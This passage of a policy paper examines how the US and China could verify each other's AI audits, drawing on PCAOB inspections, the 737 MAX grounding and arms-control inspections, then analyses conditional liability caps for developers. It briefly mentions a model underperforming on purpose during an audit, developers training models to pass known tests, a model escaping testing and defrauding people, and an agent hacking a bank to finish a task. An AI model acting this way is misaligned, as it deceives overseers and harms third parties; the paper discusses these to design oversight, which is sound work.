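The arrangement has lasted through four years of tariffs and chip controls. Inspectors have since examined the Chinese firms of Deloitte and EY, and in July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong auditor over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported. In October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, on the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards there.

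American officials still have doubts about China's compliance. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The SEC has also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) describes signs of a less assertive regulator. American inspections could therefore get weaker even if China kept every promise. An AI agreement should require each government to carry out a minimum number of checks a year and give it a right of access.

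Companies with the most sensitive papers could also avoid inspection by leaving American exchanges. Several large state-owned firms left in the third quarter of 2022, when China signed the agreement. Their departure was the main reason that the value of Chinese companies listed there fell from $1.4 trillion to $776 billion in three months, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2022). Most companies stayed, and 286 were still listed in March 2025. An AI developer could likewise keep its most sensitive model off foreign markets, so the market-access incentive would no longer apply to that model.

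The threat that worked in 2022 would also be hard to copy. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and Congress could cut off their access to it. Neither government has similar leverage over the other's AI developers, because the leading American companies do not offer their models in China and Washington is already wary of Chinese ones. But Chinese and American developers compete for customers in third countries, so a group of those countries has some of the leverage that Washington and Beijing lack.

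China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* describes the terms as reciprocal, with each side assisting the other's inspectors. Neither side agreed to rely on the other's inspections, and the PCAOB does its own, so the agreement provides cross-border verification without mutual recognition. Mutual recognition between the United States and China would have to build on a similar arrangement.

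### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's work. The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005 and agreed on detailed procedures for aircraft in 2017. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified a design, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) reviews selected parts of that work and then issues its own approval. The FAA can do the same with Chinese designs.

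Two regulators can share one agreement and still accept very different amounts of each other's work. In practice, China has accepted much more American aircraft certification than the United States has accepted Chinese certification. Chinese airlines fly large fleets of Boeing jets that the FAA certified first, while the FAA has certified a small Chinese turboprop, the Y-12. For China's first modern jet airliner, the ARJ21, the FAA sent officials to shadow the certification by China's regulator, the CAAC, and judge whether it could handle a large passenger aircraft. The ARJ21 entered service in China in 2016 without an American certificate.

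Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX tested the trust in the other direction. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. The CAAC grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The FAA told other regulators that day that the aircraft was still airworthy, and grounded it only on 13 March, after most of the world had done so.

In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development. Under a long-standing programme, the FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf, and its own engineers did not fully understand the revised system. An international panel that included the CAAC reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the software worked, and that there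 were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved the work. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with American prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. The American certificate was genuine, but the CAAC could not easily tell from it which checks the FAA had done itself. AI audits have the same weakness at the lowest assurance level, where the auditor depends heavily on what the developer provides. Audit reports used in another country should therefore list which tests the auditor ran, which the developer ran and which nobody repeated. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who grant approvals on its behalf, but it kept delegation because the FAA lacks the staff to do all the work itself, as AI regulators will too.

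Restoring recognition took much longer than withdrawing it. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and European regulators followed in January 2021. The CAAC held its own test flight and approved Boeing's changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Real safety work and the pandemic caused some of the delay, and many observers suspected that the trade dispute also played a part. Outsiders could not tell how much, because China had not committed in advance to any conditions for letting the aircraft back. But China withdrew recognition from only this aircraft type, so other Boeing jets kept flying, and the 2017 procedures stayed in force.

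### Observing, repeating and joining an audit

In an observed audit, officials from the importing country sit in while the other country's auditors test a model, as the FAA did with the ARJ21. They learn whether the auditors know how to get past a model's safeguards, how long they keep trying, and whether they write down results that the developer dislikes. But people take more care when someone is watching, so a good performance is better evidence of competence than of everyday honesty. The observers see the test questions and the model's answers, which can themselves be dangerous when the subject is biological weapons, but they do not need to see the weights or the training methods. Governments could start observing each other's audits now.

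Another option is to recheck a sample of finished audits. The cheaper method is to review the record, as the PCAOB does. Inspectors rescore the auditor's saved transcripts and check whether they support the conclusion. This catches careless work, but it would not catch an auditor who invented the transcripts. The stronger method is to rerun the tests on the model, which requires the developer to keep an exact copy of the audited version, with the same tools and settings. Otherwise, a different result may only mean that the model or its setup has changed.

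To run the tests again, the foreign team needs a private connection to the model, preferably with its safeguards off. This exposes more, because it gives a rival's experts an unusually good look at what the model can do, and perhaps enough answers to help train a model of their own. The developer can limit the number of queries and keep the connection inside a supervised office. Government institutes already test closed models this way at home, so the technique is ready, but American and Chinese testers have no legal right to do the same with each other's models.

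In joint testing, teams from both countries test one model side by side and settle any disagreement before they leave. Each team sees the result for itself, so neither has to trust the other's report. This puts the testers' secrets at more risk than the developer's, because each side shows the other its best methods, and the American cyber tests are classified. Institutes from friendly countries have already run joint exercises, so the method is ready. Countries can also work together after an accident. The panel on the 737 MAX is a good precedent, because Chinese officials helped examine how an American regulator had failed.

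### Confirming a result without exposing the model

A secure room would let inspectors test a secret model and take away only the result. The developer would bring the model and the inspectors their tests, and the computers in the room would have no outside connection. Both sides would agree beforehand what may leave the room, such as a single pass or fail, and destroy the storage afterwards. Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a similar idea for plutonium from nuclear weapons, in which a shielded instrument would take secret measurements and show only whether the item met the agreed criteria. No government put it into regular use.

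The hard part is agreeing on which computers to use. The developer's government worries that the inspectors have hidden a transmitter in the computers, and the inspectors worry that the government has rigged them to produce a false score. A partial remedy is to buy more computers than necessary, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest.

Special hardware could replace some of this mutual inspection. Many modern processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit with such a chip would go roughly as follows:

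1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the weights. Changing even one weight would change the code.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted tests.
3. The chip runs the tests and signs a statement that gives the model's fingerprint, the test program's fingerprint and the score.
4. A foreign government checks the signature against the chip maker's public key.

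The government then knows which file was tested and with which program, though it has seen neither. It does not know whether the tests were any good, or whether the model did badly on purpose. It also has to check that the developer uses the fingerprinted model, and not a more capable version withheld from the audit.

Researchers have built working prototypes. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 inside sealed hardware. But cloud companies use these chips mainly to keep out remote attackers, and a developer being audited has the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academics presented an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used less than $1,000 of equipment to record the traffic between a processor and its memory and extract keys that would let them forge signed statements. A government that wanted to fake an audit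 could afford far better equipment. China also has little reason to trust a signature that depends on an American chip maker's key.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted chip. Such a proof shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing anything else about the model. Producing one has so far taken vastly more computing than running the model, which makes it impractical for long tests of the largest models. For the next few years, secure hardware is better suited to supporting inspectors, for example by showing that the model in use is the one they tested.

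### Staying on site

Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, learn the most about its models, including unreleased ones, but they also see the most secrets. No government has placed such evaluators in a rival country's laboratories. In June the United States cut off all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors observe the training of a new model.

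Inspectors can learn something useful without entering the laboratory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. They checked what came out but had no general right to see how the factories worked.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply a similar approach to computing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their plan goes far beyond audits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition led by the United States and China would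 enforce these limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how they are used.

Monitors would first establish whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on them, so that it could later rely on fewer inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply records, power use and whistleblowers, and governments could demand inspections at short notice.

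Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they acknowledge that the political will is missing and that verification could leak sensitive information. Unless on-chip mechanisms become reliable, the plan would also need a very large number of inspectors.

A government that doesn't want a halt could still borrow the part about chips, because it covers a gap that audits leave. Auditors examine the models that a developer declares. If a company trains another one in secret, the importing country will be wrong about the danger even if every certificate is accurate. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when it emerged that Iraq, whose declared nuclear sites had passed inspection, was running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Counting chips would at least show how much computing power the declared models don't account for.

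### How many audits to re-check

Suppose a country's auditors complete 20 audits in a year and 3 of them are defective. The importing government does not know which, so it re-checks 5 at random. The chance of missing all three is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or 40%, so the government has a 60% chance of finding at least one. If it re-checks 10, the chance of missing all three falls to 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 11%, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 89%.

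These figures assume that a re-check always detects a defective audit and that there are three defective audits to find. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

| Audits re-checked, out of 20 | 3 defective, always recognised | 3 defective, recognised half the time | 1 defective, always recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60% | 34% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 59% | 50% |
| 15 | 99% | 76% | 75% |
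| 20 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Sampling is good at exposing a generally careless audit profession, but much worse at exposing a government that protects one favoured company, because there is only one bad audit to find. Five random re-checks would find it 25% of the time, which is barely enough to deter cheating in the simplest case worked out earlier.

Choosing which audits to re-check by risk helps the government catch bad audits of the most capable models. If it always re-checked the four most capable models and picked four more at random from the other sixteen, a bad audit of a top model would certainly be in the sample, and any other bad audit would have a 25% chance. The PCAOB also chooses partly by risk, so its results are a poor guide to the average audit, as the Center for Audit Quality points out. Seven deficient audits out of eight showed that Chinese firms had a serious problem,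 but not that seven eighths of all their audits were deficient.

Keeping the selection secret is as important as the number of files checked. If auditors know in advance which four files foreign inspectors will open, they can do only those four properly. The checking government should choose the files without any say from the host government, and announce its selection only after the auditors have closed their files. The first of the PCAOB's three terms gives the checking government that control over the selection.

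### After a failed check

A failed re-check can mean that the auditor was dishonest, that the two teams used different methods, or that their results differed by chance. If honest teams disagree by chance in 5% of re-checks, a government that re-checks 10 sound audits has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm led to suspension, recognition would break down within a few years even if everyone behaved well, so the first responses should be mild and quick. The steps below are illustrative, and their deadlines are invented.

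| Step | When a government takes it | Deadline | What happens to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | A re-check differs from the audit by more than an agreed margin | The auditor replies within 5 working days | They stay on sale |
| Repeat audit | The reply does not explain the difference | A joint team finishes within 30 days | The model in question cannot enter new markets |
| Suspension of one auditor | The joint team finds that the auditor missed or hid a danger | Immediate | Every model the auditor passed in the past year needs a new audit |
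| Suspension of recognition | The other government obstructs a check, or several of its auditors fail | 10 days after written notice | No new audit from that country counts, and importers review existing ones, riskiest first |

At any step, a government that finds a model immediately dangerous should be able to take it off its own market first and argue its case afterwards, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX.

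Similarly, in the American system for financial audits, the board punishes individual firms for bad work and keeps the trading ban for obstruction by a government. In November 2023 it found that a mainland firm, Shandong Haoxin, had issued a false audit report and used another firm's draft papers as its own. The board fined the firm $750,000, barred it from accepting new clients under the board's rules, and made it pay for an independent monitor (PCAOB (2023)). Other Chinese auditors kept working. If the only penalty had been to delist every Chinese company, the board would probably have hesitated to report the fraud.

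Suspending a whole country should depend on what its government does. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* quotes the PCAOB's rule that a foreign authority's general position on inspections can justify a finding against the entire jurisdiction. The board can make that finding at any time, without waiting for an annual review. The trading ban follows only after repeated findings, and Congress has shortened the wait from three years to two. That delay gave China time to back down before anyone lost money. Two years would be far too long for AI, where a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. The one year that the PCAOB gives firms to fix weaknesses in their quality controls before publishing those weaknesses would also be far too long.

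The agreement should also set out how a suspended country regains recognition. Reasonable conditions would be a completed set of re-checks chosen by the other side, as in Hong Kong in 2022, and a deadline for the importing government to decide. Without these conditions, a suspension that began for safety reasons can become leverage in another dispute, as many people suspected happened with the 737 MAX.

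### Inspectors as spies

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The UN disbanded that inspection body the same year. A foreign inspector at an AI developer could do even more damage, because one file of weights contains most of the value of a model that cost billions of dollars to build. A few remarks about a training method might also save a rival months of work. An inspector who learns how to get past a model's safeguards would also know how to attack the people who use it.

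Developers can also spy on inspectors. A developer that watches foreign inspectors at work learns what they test for, and can train its next model to pass those tests without making it safer. Inspectors therefore need to keep some of their tests secret or change them every time.

Older agreements let host countries protect their secrets from inspectors. A state can reject individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers unrelated to the inspection, but must then show in another way that it is complying. An AI agreement could also require inspectors to use only the host's computers, carry no devices in or out, and work for an international body or a neutral country. Each government should have a fixed number of refusals, because a government that could reject anyone would reject the most skilled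 inspectors.

Both countries would also have to change some of their own rules. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so a developer could break the law by answering an inspector's question. China's laws on state secrets and data raise the same problem. The 2022 agreement dealt with this by having Chinese regulators arrange the transfer of papers and the appearance of witnesses. This satisfied Beijing but gave it a chance to see evidence or talk to witnesses before the Americans did. The PCAOB could accept this because accounting papers are hard to rewrite convincingly at short notice. A developer could swap one version of a model for another in minutes, so AI inspectors would need the fingerprint before the host knew which audit they had picked.

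The risk of spying depends on how the auditors are checked. Foreign inspectors have nothing to steal from a model whose weights are already public, and they can learn little from re-reading an auditor's transcripts once both sides have removed the most dangerous answers. The risk is greatest when inspectors have continuing access to unreleased models, which are also the models governments most want to know about. For these, the United States and China may have to settle for a compromise in which each country's own evaluators work inside its laboratories and foreign inspectors check the evaluators. The inspectors would interview each evaluator alone, re-read the evaluators' records and choose a few results to confirm in a secure room. An evaluator willing to lie for the home government could still deceive them, but would have to give an account that matched those of colleagues the inspectors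 had also questioned.

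## Setting a liability cap and its conditions

If governments can rely on each other's auditors, they can make a valid audit the condition for a liability cap. The cap's value to a developer and its cost to everyone else depend on how much the developer would owe without it.

### What developers face now

In the United States, people harmed by an AI model mostly have to rely on general state law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to apply a negligence rule rather than strict liability, at least if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The hospitals in the earlier illustration would then have to prove that the developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out which safeguards are reasonable. But a court can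 sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself, as it might when a self-driving car runs a red light.

Developers also use contracts to pass the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. These terms bind the customer but not a hospital that never signed them.

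In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the maker of a defective product has to compensate victims even if the maker was careful. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured when a hospital's computers failed could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not. The 1985 directive let member countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from one defect. The revised directive drops that option and forbids national laws that limit what an injured person can recover, so no EU country could adopt an AI cap for these claims by itself.

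The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with other claims. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume that a developer's breach of certain safety duties caused the harm unless the developer showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the directive in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. France had led the opposition, doubting that it was needed on top of national law. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that the withdrawal leaves companies with 27 different sets of national rules. The hospital's chances would therefore depend on which country it was in.

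China's Civil Code makes producers strictly liable for defective products but usually requires victims to prove fault for other harm. In a case about a chatbot's false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The Code's rule on highly dangerous activities would suit a conditional cap, because legal limits on compensation for those activities do not protect anyone who caused the harm intentionally or through gross negligence.

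### Proposals to protect developers

Immunity blocks a kind of claim whether or not the company took care, usually with narrow exceptions, whereas a safe harbour protects only companies that follow set rules. For example, American law gave the makers of Covid-19 vaccines immunity from most injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A bill's terms are a better guide than its title to the kind of protection it offers, and none of the three best-known American proposals to protect AI developers would cap liability.

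Ball justifies his safe harbour for customers' misuse by comparing AI to the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying the call. He also thinks lawsuits compensate people inefficiently. By the estimates he cites, about half of what defendants pay in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing and defrauds strangers. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection from liability for the Hugging Face attack. If the government revokes a certifier's licence, Ball would also remove protection from every developer it certified, which gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known for easy passes.

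The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers errors by AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. Its official purpose is "to establish immunity from civil liability", but the immunity is conditional, which makes it closer to a safe harbour. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its specification, redacting only trade secrets unrelated to safety. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that the developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant failure, and would lose protection for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. The bill does not require an outside audit.

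OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Ball's optional threshold, by contrast, protects developers only in smaller accidents.

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million that only the state's attorney general can seek. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that it creates no new right for victims to sue, but it does not cap developers' liability either. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so governments can sometimes get developers to accept audits without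 limiting developers' liability.

### Proposals to make developers pay more

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a ban on superintelligence, proposes the opposite of the bill that OpenAI backed. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If several frontier developers helped develop a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products under state law and make the adequacy of testing before release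 one factor in judging whether a model was defective, so an audit report could help either side in court.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A company that knowingly ran such an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also let hacking victims sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems and failures to warn, according to Leake & Andersson's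 *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's certification | Safe harbour for customers' misuse | Academic proposal |
| RISE Act | Protection from claims over errors in professional use | In a Senate committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from claims over the largest disasters | Not law |
| Future of Life Institute bills | Strict liability for catastrophes, product liability for other harm | Model texts for legislators |
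| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft released in October |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability | Not passed |

Federal bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A cap would face opposition in both parties, since Hawley supports more liability and Treasury Secretary Bessent has refused to consider an exemption.

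Part of that opposition comes from confusing an antitrust waiver with a limit on liability. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law. The waiver would protect their talks but would not affect a hospital's claim for damages. FedScoop reports that Bessent nevertheless told the House committee that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption". Hawley, who also opposes the waiver, correctly described it as an antitrust exemption. Bessent had some grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI had backed a real limit on liability in Illinois. An international agreement should put the two subjects in separate articles, so that a vote for safety talks is not mistaken for a vote to limit victims' claims.

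### When a developer cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay all the damages they might owe. Raising such a company's legal liability doesn't make it more careful, because it already couldn't pay. A conditional liability cap might help by rewarding care.

In a hypothetical example, a developer that could pay at most $30 billion has a 2% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. A $400 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent $500 million of harm on average, so the precaution is worth taking. Assume for now that the developer is strictly liable and cares only about its average cost.

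With unlimited liability, taking the precaution costs the developer $400 million plus 1% of $30 billion, or $700 million. Skipping it costs 2% of $30 billion, or $600 million, so the developer skips it. If a $10 billion cap applies only when an audit confirms the precaution, the developer takes it, because doing so now costs $400 million plus 1% of $10 billion, or $500 million, while skipping it still costs $600 million. If the cap has no conditions, skipping the precaution costs only 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, and the developer skips it again.

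The table adds the harm that nobody pays victims for, again as an average, and a law that simply requires the precaution.

| Rule | Precaution taken | Developer's cost | Victims' unpaid harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited liability | No | $600 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| $10 billion cap, no conditions | No | $200 million | $800 million | $1,000 million |
| $10 billion cap, audit required | Yes | $500 million | $400 million | $900 million |
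| Precaution required by law, no cap | Yes | $700 million | $200 million | $900 million |

The conditional cap halves the chance of a disaster. But if one happened, victims would receive $10 billion instead of $30 billion, so their average unpaid loss stays at $400 million, and the developer keeps the whole $100 million that the precaution saves. Victims would do better if the law required the precaution and left liability unchanged. This is a serious objection to caps, because any government that can audit the precaution can, in principle, also require it. The best reply is that no government can legislate for another, and a cap may persuade a country or its developers to accept audits they would otherwise refuse. That reply is weaker where developers already accept audits, as in Illinois.

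The case for the cap also depends on strict liability. If courts followed Calo's prediction and held only careless developers liable, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing after a disaster. It would therefore take the precaution even without a cap, paying $400 million instead of an average of $600 million in damages. But if victims had less than a two-thirds chance of proving carelessness, skipping the precaution would be cheaper. Rules that make developers disclose evidence, like those in the withdrawn European directive, would therefore give developers some of the same incentive as a conditional cap, without reducing victims' compensation.

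Not all developers need the extra incentive, either. In the example, a developer that could pay more than $40 billion would take the precaution even with unlimited liability. Investors value the leading American developers at far more than that, but a company's market value can collapse after a disaster, when victims need the money.

### How good the audit has to be

The conditional cap fails if the audit is poor. If a developer that skips the precaution has a chance f of passing anyway, skipping costs it an average of $600 million minus f × $400 million. The precaution costs $500 million, so it is cheaper only if f is below 25%, which means the auditor must catch more than three quarters of the developers that skip it. If every developer passes, the cap is in practice unconditional and developers will not take the precaution.

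An investigation after a disaster can make up for a weak audit. Suppose that half of the developers that skip the precaution pass the audit anyway, but investigators later discover the omission in 60% of those cases and remove the cap. A developer that skips the precaution then has a 20% chance of keeping the cap instead of 50%, and taking the precaution becomes worthwhile again. This works only if the missing precaution is enough by itself to end the cap. If victims also had to prove that the developer deliberately deceived the auditor, developers would lose the cap much less often.

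Even a perfect audit covers only the precautions auditors check. Suppose the developer has already taken the audited precaution, and a second one that auditors don't check would cost $100 million and halve the remaining 1% chance of harm. With unlimited liability, the second precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by $150 million, so the developer would take it. With the $10 billion cap, the developer would not take it, because it would reduce expected liability by only $50 million, which is less than it costs.

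### The amount

The $10 billion cap in the example could be higher. The developer takes the precaution as long as $400 million plus 1% of the cap is less than $600 million, which is true of any cap below $20 billion. At $19 billion, victims' average unpaid harm would fall from $400 million to $310 million, and the developer would still save $10 million by taking the precaution. But a higher cap requires a better audit, because the developer gains less from taking the precaution. With a $15 billion cap, the audit would have to catch five in six developers that skip it, compared with three in four at $10 billion.

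Real negotiators will not know these probabilities, and developers have an interest in exaggerating the cost of precautions, so a sensible approach is to start with a high cap and lower it only if developers refuse to join. A single cap for every company also works badly. A $10 billion cap is worth a great deal to a company with $300 billion and nothing to one with $5 billion, although the smaller company may take more risks. Maritime law limits a shipowner's liability by the size of the ship, and an AI agreement could similarly set the cap as a share of what a developer could pay. The agreement should also adjust the cap for inflation, as the Montreal Convention on air travel does every five years.

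A cap also needs a rule for sharing the money. If a disaster causes $50 billion in losses and liability is capped at $10 billion, victims get an average of 20 cents on the dollar, and those who sue first could take everything. Under the maritime rules, a shipowner can pay the limited sum into a fund that claimants share in proportion to their losses. An AI agreement could do the same but pay for deaths and injuries before property damage.

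### Per event or per year

A flaw in one model can cause harm in thousands of places. Suppose attackers use the same flaw to shut down 40 hospital groups over a year, and each loses $400 million. If each attack is a separate event, none reaches the $500 million cap in the earlier illustration, and the developer owes the full $16 billion. If all the attacks count as one event, it owes $500 million.

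The agreement therefore has to define what counts as one event. Counting all harm from one flaw together is simple, but once the first few attacks had used up the cap, the developer could leave the flaw unfixed at no extra cost. A better rule would count harm from the same flaw as one event until the developer learns of the flaw and has had a short time, such as 72 hours, to fix it. Later harm would fall under a new cap. An annual cap would be more predictable for developers and would avoid arguments about causes, but a company that reached it in March would have little financial reason to be careful until January.

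### Which harms

A cap that follows Ball's distinction would cover harm from customers' misuse but not from a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers would therefore remain fully liable for the accidents they can do most to prevent. Some disasters would be hard to classify, such as when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and it hacks a bank to complete it.

A draft must also settle whether the cap covers punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate. Weil suggests that courts use them after a near miss, an accident small enough for the company to pay for but closely related to a catastrophe that it could not pay for. This would put pressure on the company while it still had money to lose. A cap that included punitive damages would weaken this remedy, so a draft could exclude near misses from the cap. Weil notes that the remedy fails if a catastrophe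 comes without warning. A conditional cap may be more useful for that kind of danger.

The agreement should also settle who pays for harm above the cap. If a court can make a cloud provider or the company that ran the agent pay for it, the developer's protection comes at their expense. A developer could also use contracts to make its customers reimburse what it still owes under the cap. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, and the agreement should include the same rule.

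### Losing the cap

American law on oil spills shows how much the exceptions to a liability cap matter. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, federal law limited a company's liability for damages to $75 million on top of clean-up costs, unless gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill. BP waived the limit, and the disaster cost it more than $60 billion.

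Recklessness is hard to prove, and an exception limited to recklessness would protect a merely careless developer. The oil law's other exception, a breach of safety rules, suits an audit-based cap better. A developer would lose the cap if it broke one of the conditions in its audit and the breach contributed to the harm. It should also lose the cap for hiding test results or incidents from the auditor, even if the concealment didn't contribute to the harm, because concealment defeats the purpose of making the cap depend on an audit. Small paperwork errors shouldn't count, or claimants would look for one in every lawsuit and the cap would give developers little certainty.

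Under Ball's rule, all of an auditor's clients lose protection together. Applying this rule to past events would be harsh, since a careful developer might owe billions because of its auditor's work for another client. Ending protection only for future events and giving clients a few weeks to find another auditor would be fairer.

### Expiry

Developers change models often, so the cap should cover only the audited version and minor updates to it. The RISE Act allows 30 days for updating documents, which would be too long if a developer could sell a much more capable model under the old audit in the meantime.

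Harm can also come long after an audit. Suppose an audit is valid for 2027, thieves steal the model's weights that year, and they use them in an attack in 2029. If the cap depended on the date of release, it would protect the developer indefinitely. If it depended on the date of harm, the developer would need a current audit of the old model, which would give it a reason to keep checking the model for newly discovered dangers. Using the date of harm is safer, but it is costly for developers that publish weights and cannot recall them. The Future of Life Institute proposes making developers of open models strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

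The law that creates the cap should expire too, perhaps after five years. Legislators would have to look at what audits had found and what victims had received before renewing it. Five years is longer than most models stay on sale, so developers would still know the rules for each model they release.

### Overriding American state law

Congress can replace state injury law with a federal cap, but it has to do so explicitly. The federal oil-spill law, for example, lets states impose additional liability for the same spill. State legislatures could pass their own caps, but a Texas court would probably apply Texas law to people injured there, even if Illinois had passed a cap. Some state constitutions, including those of Arizona and Kentucky, also forbid limits on damages for injury or death.

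The current debate about preemption (overriding state AI laws) is mostly about regulation. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Overriding those laws would leave a hospital's negligence claim intact, so a liability cap would need its own clause.

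Even the narrower kind of preemption is losing support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act in the House would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a revised outline in November 2026 under which stricter state laws would survive. If Congress will not override state audit rules, it is unlikely to override the right to sue for full damages.

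A treaty could also override state law, as the Montreal Convention does for claims against airlines. Two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. A statute normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House, so either would be hard to pass.

### Foreign courts and judgments

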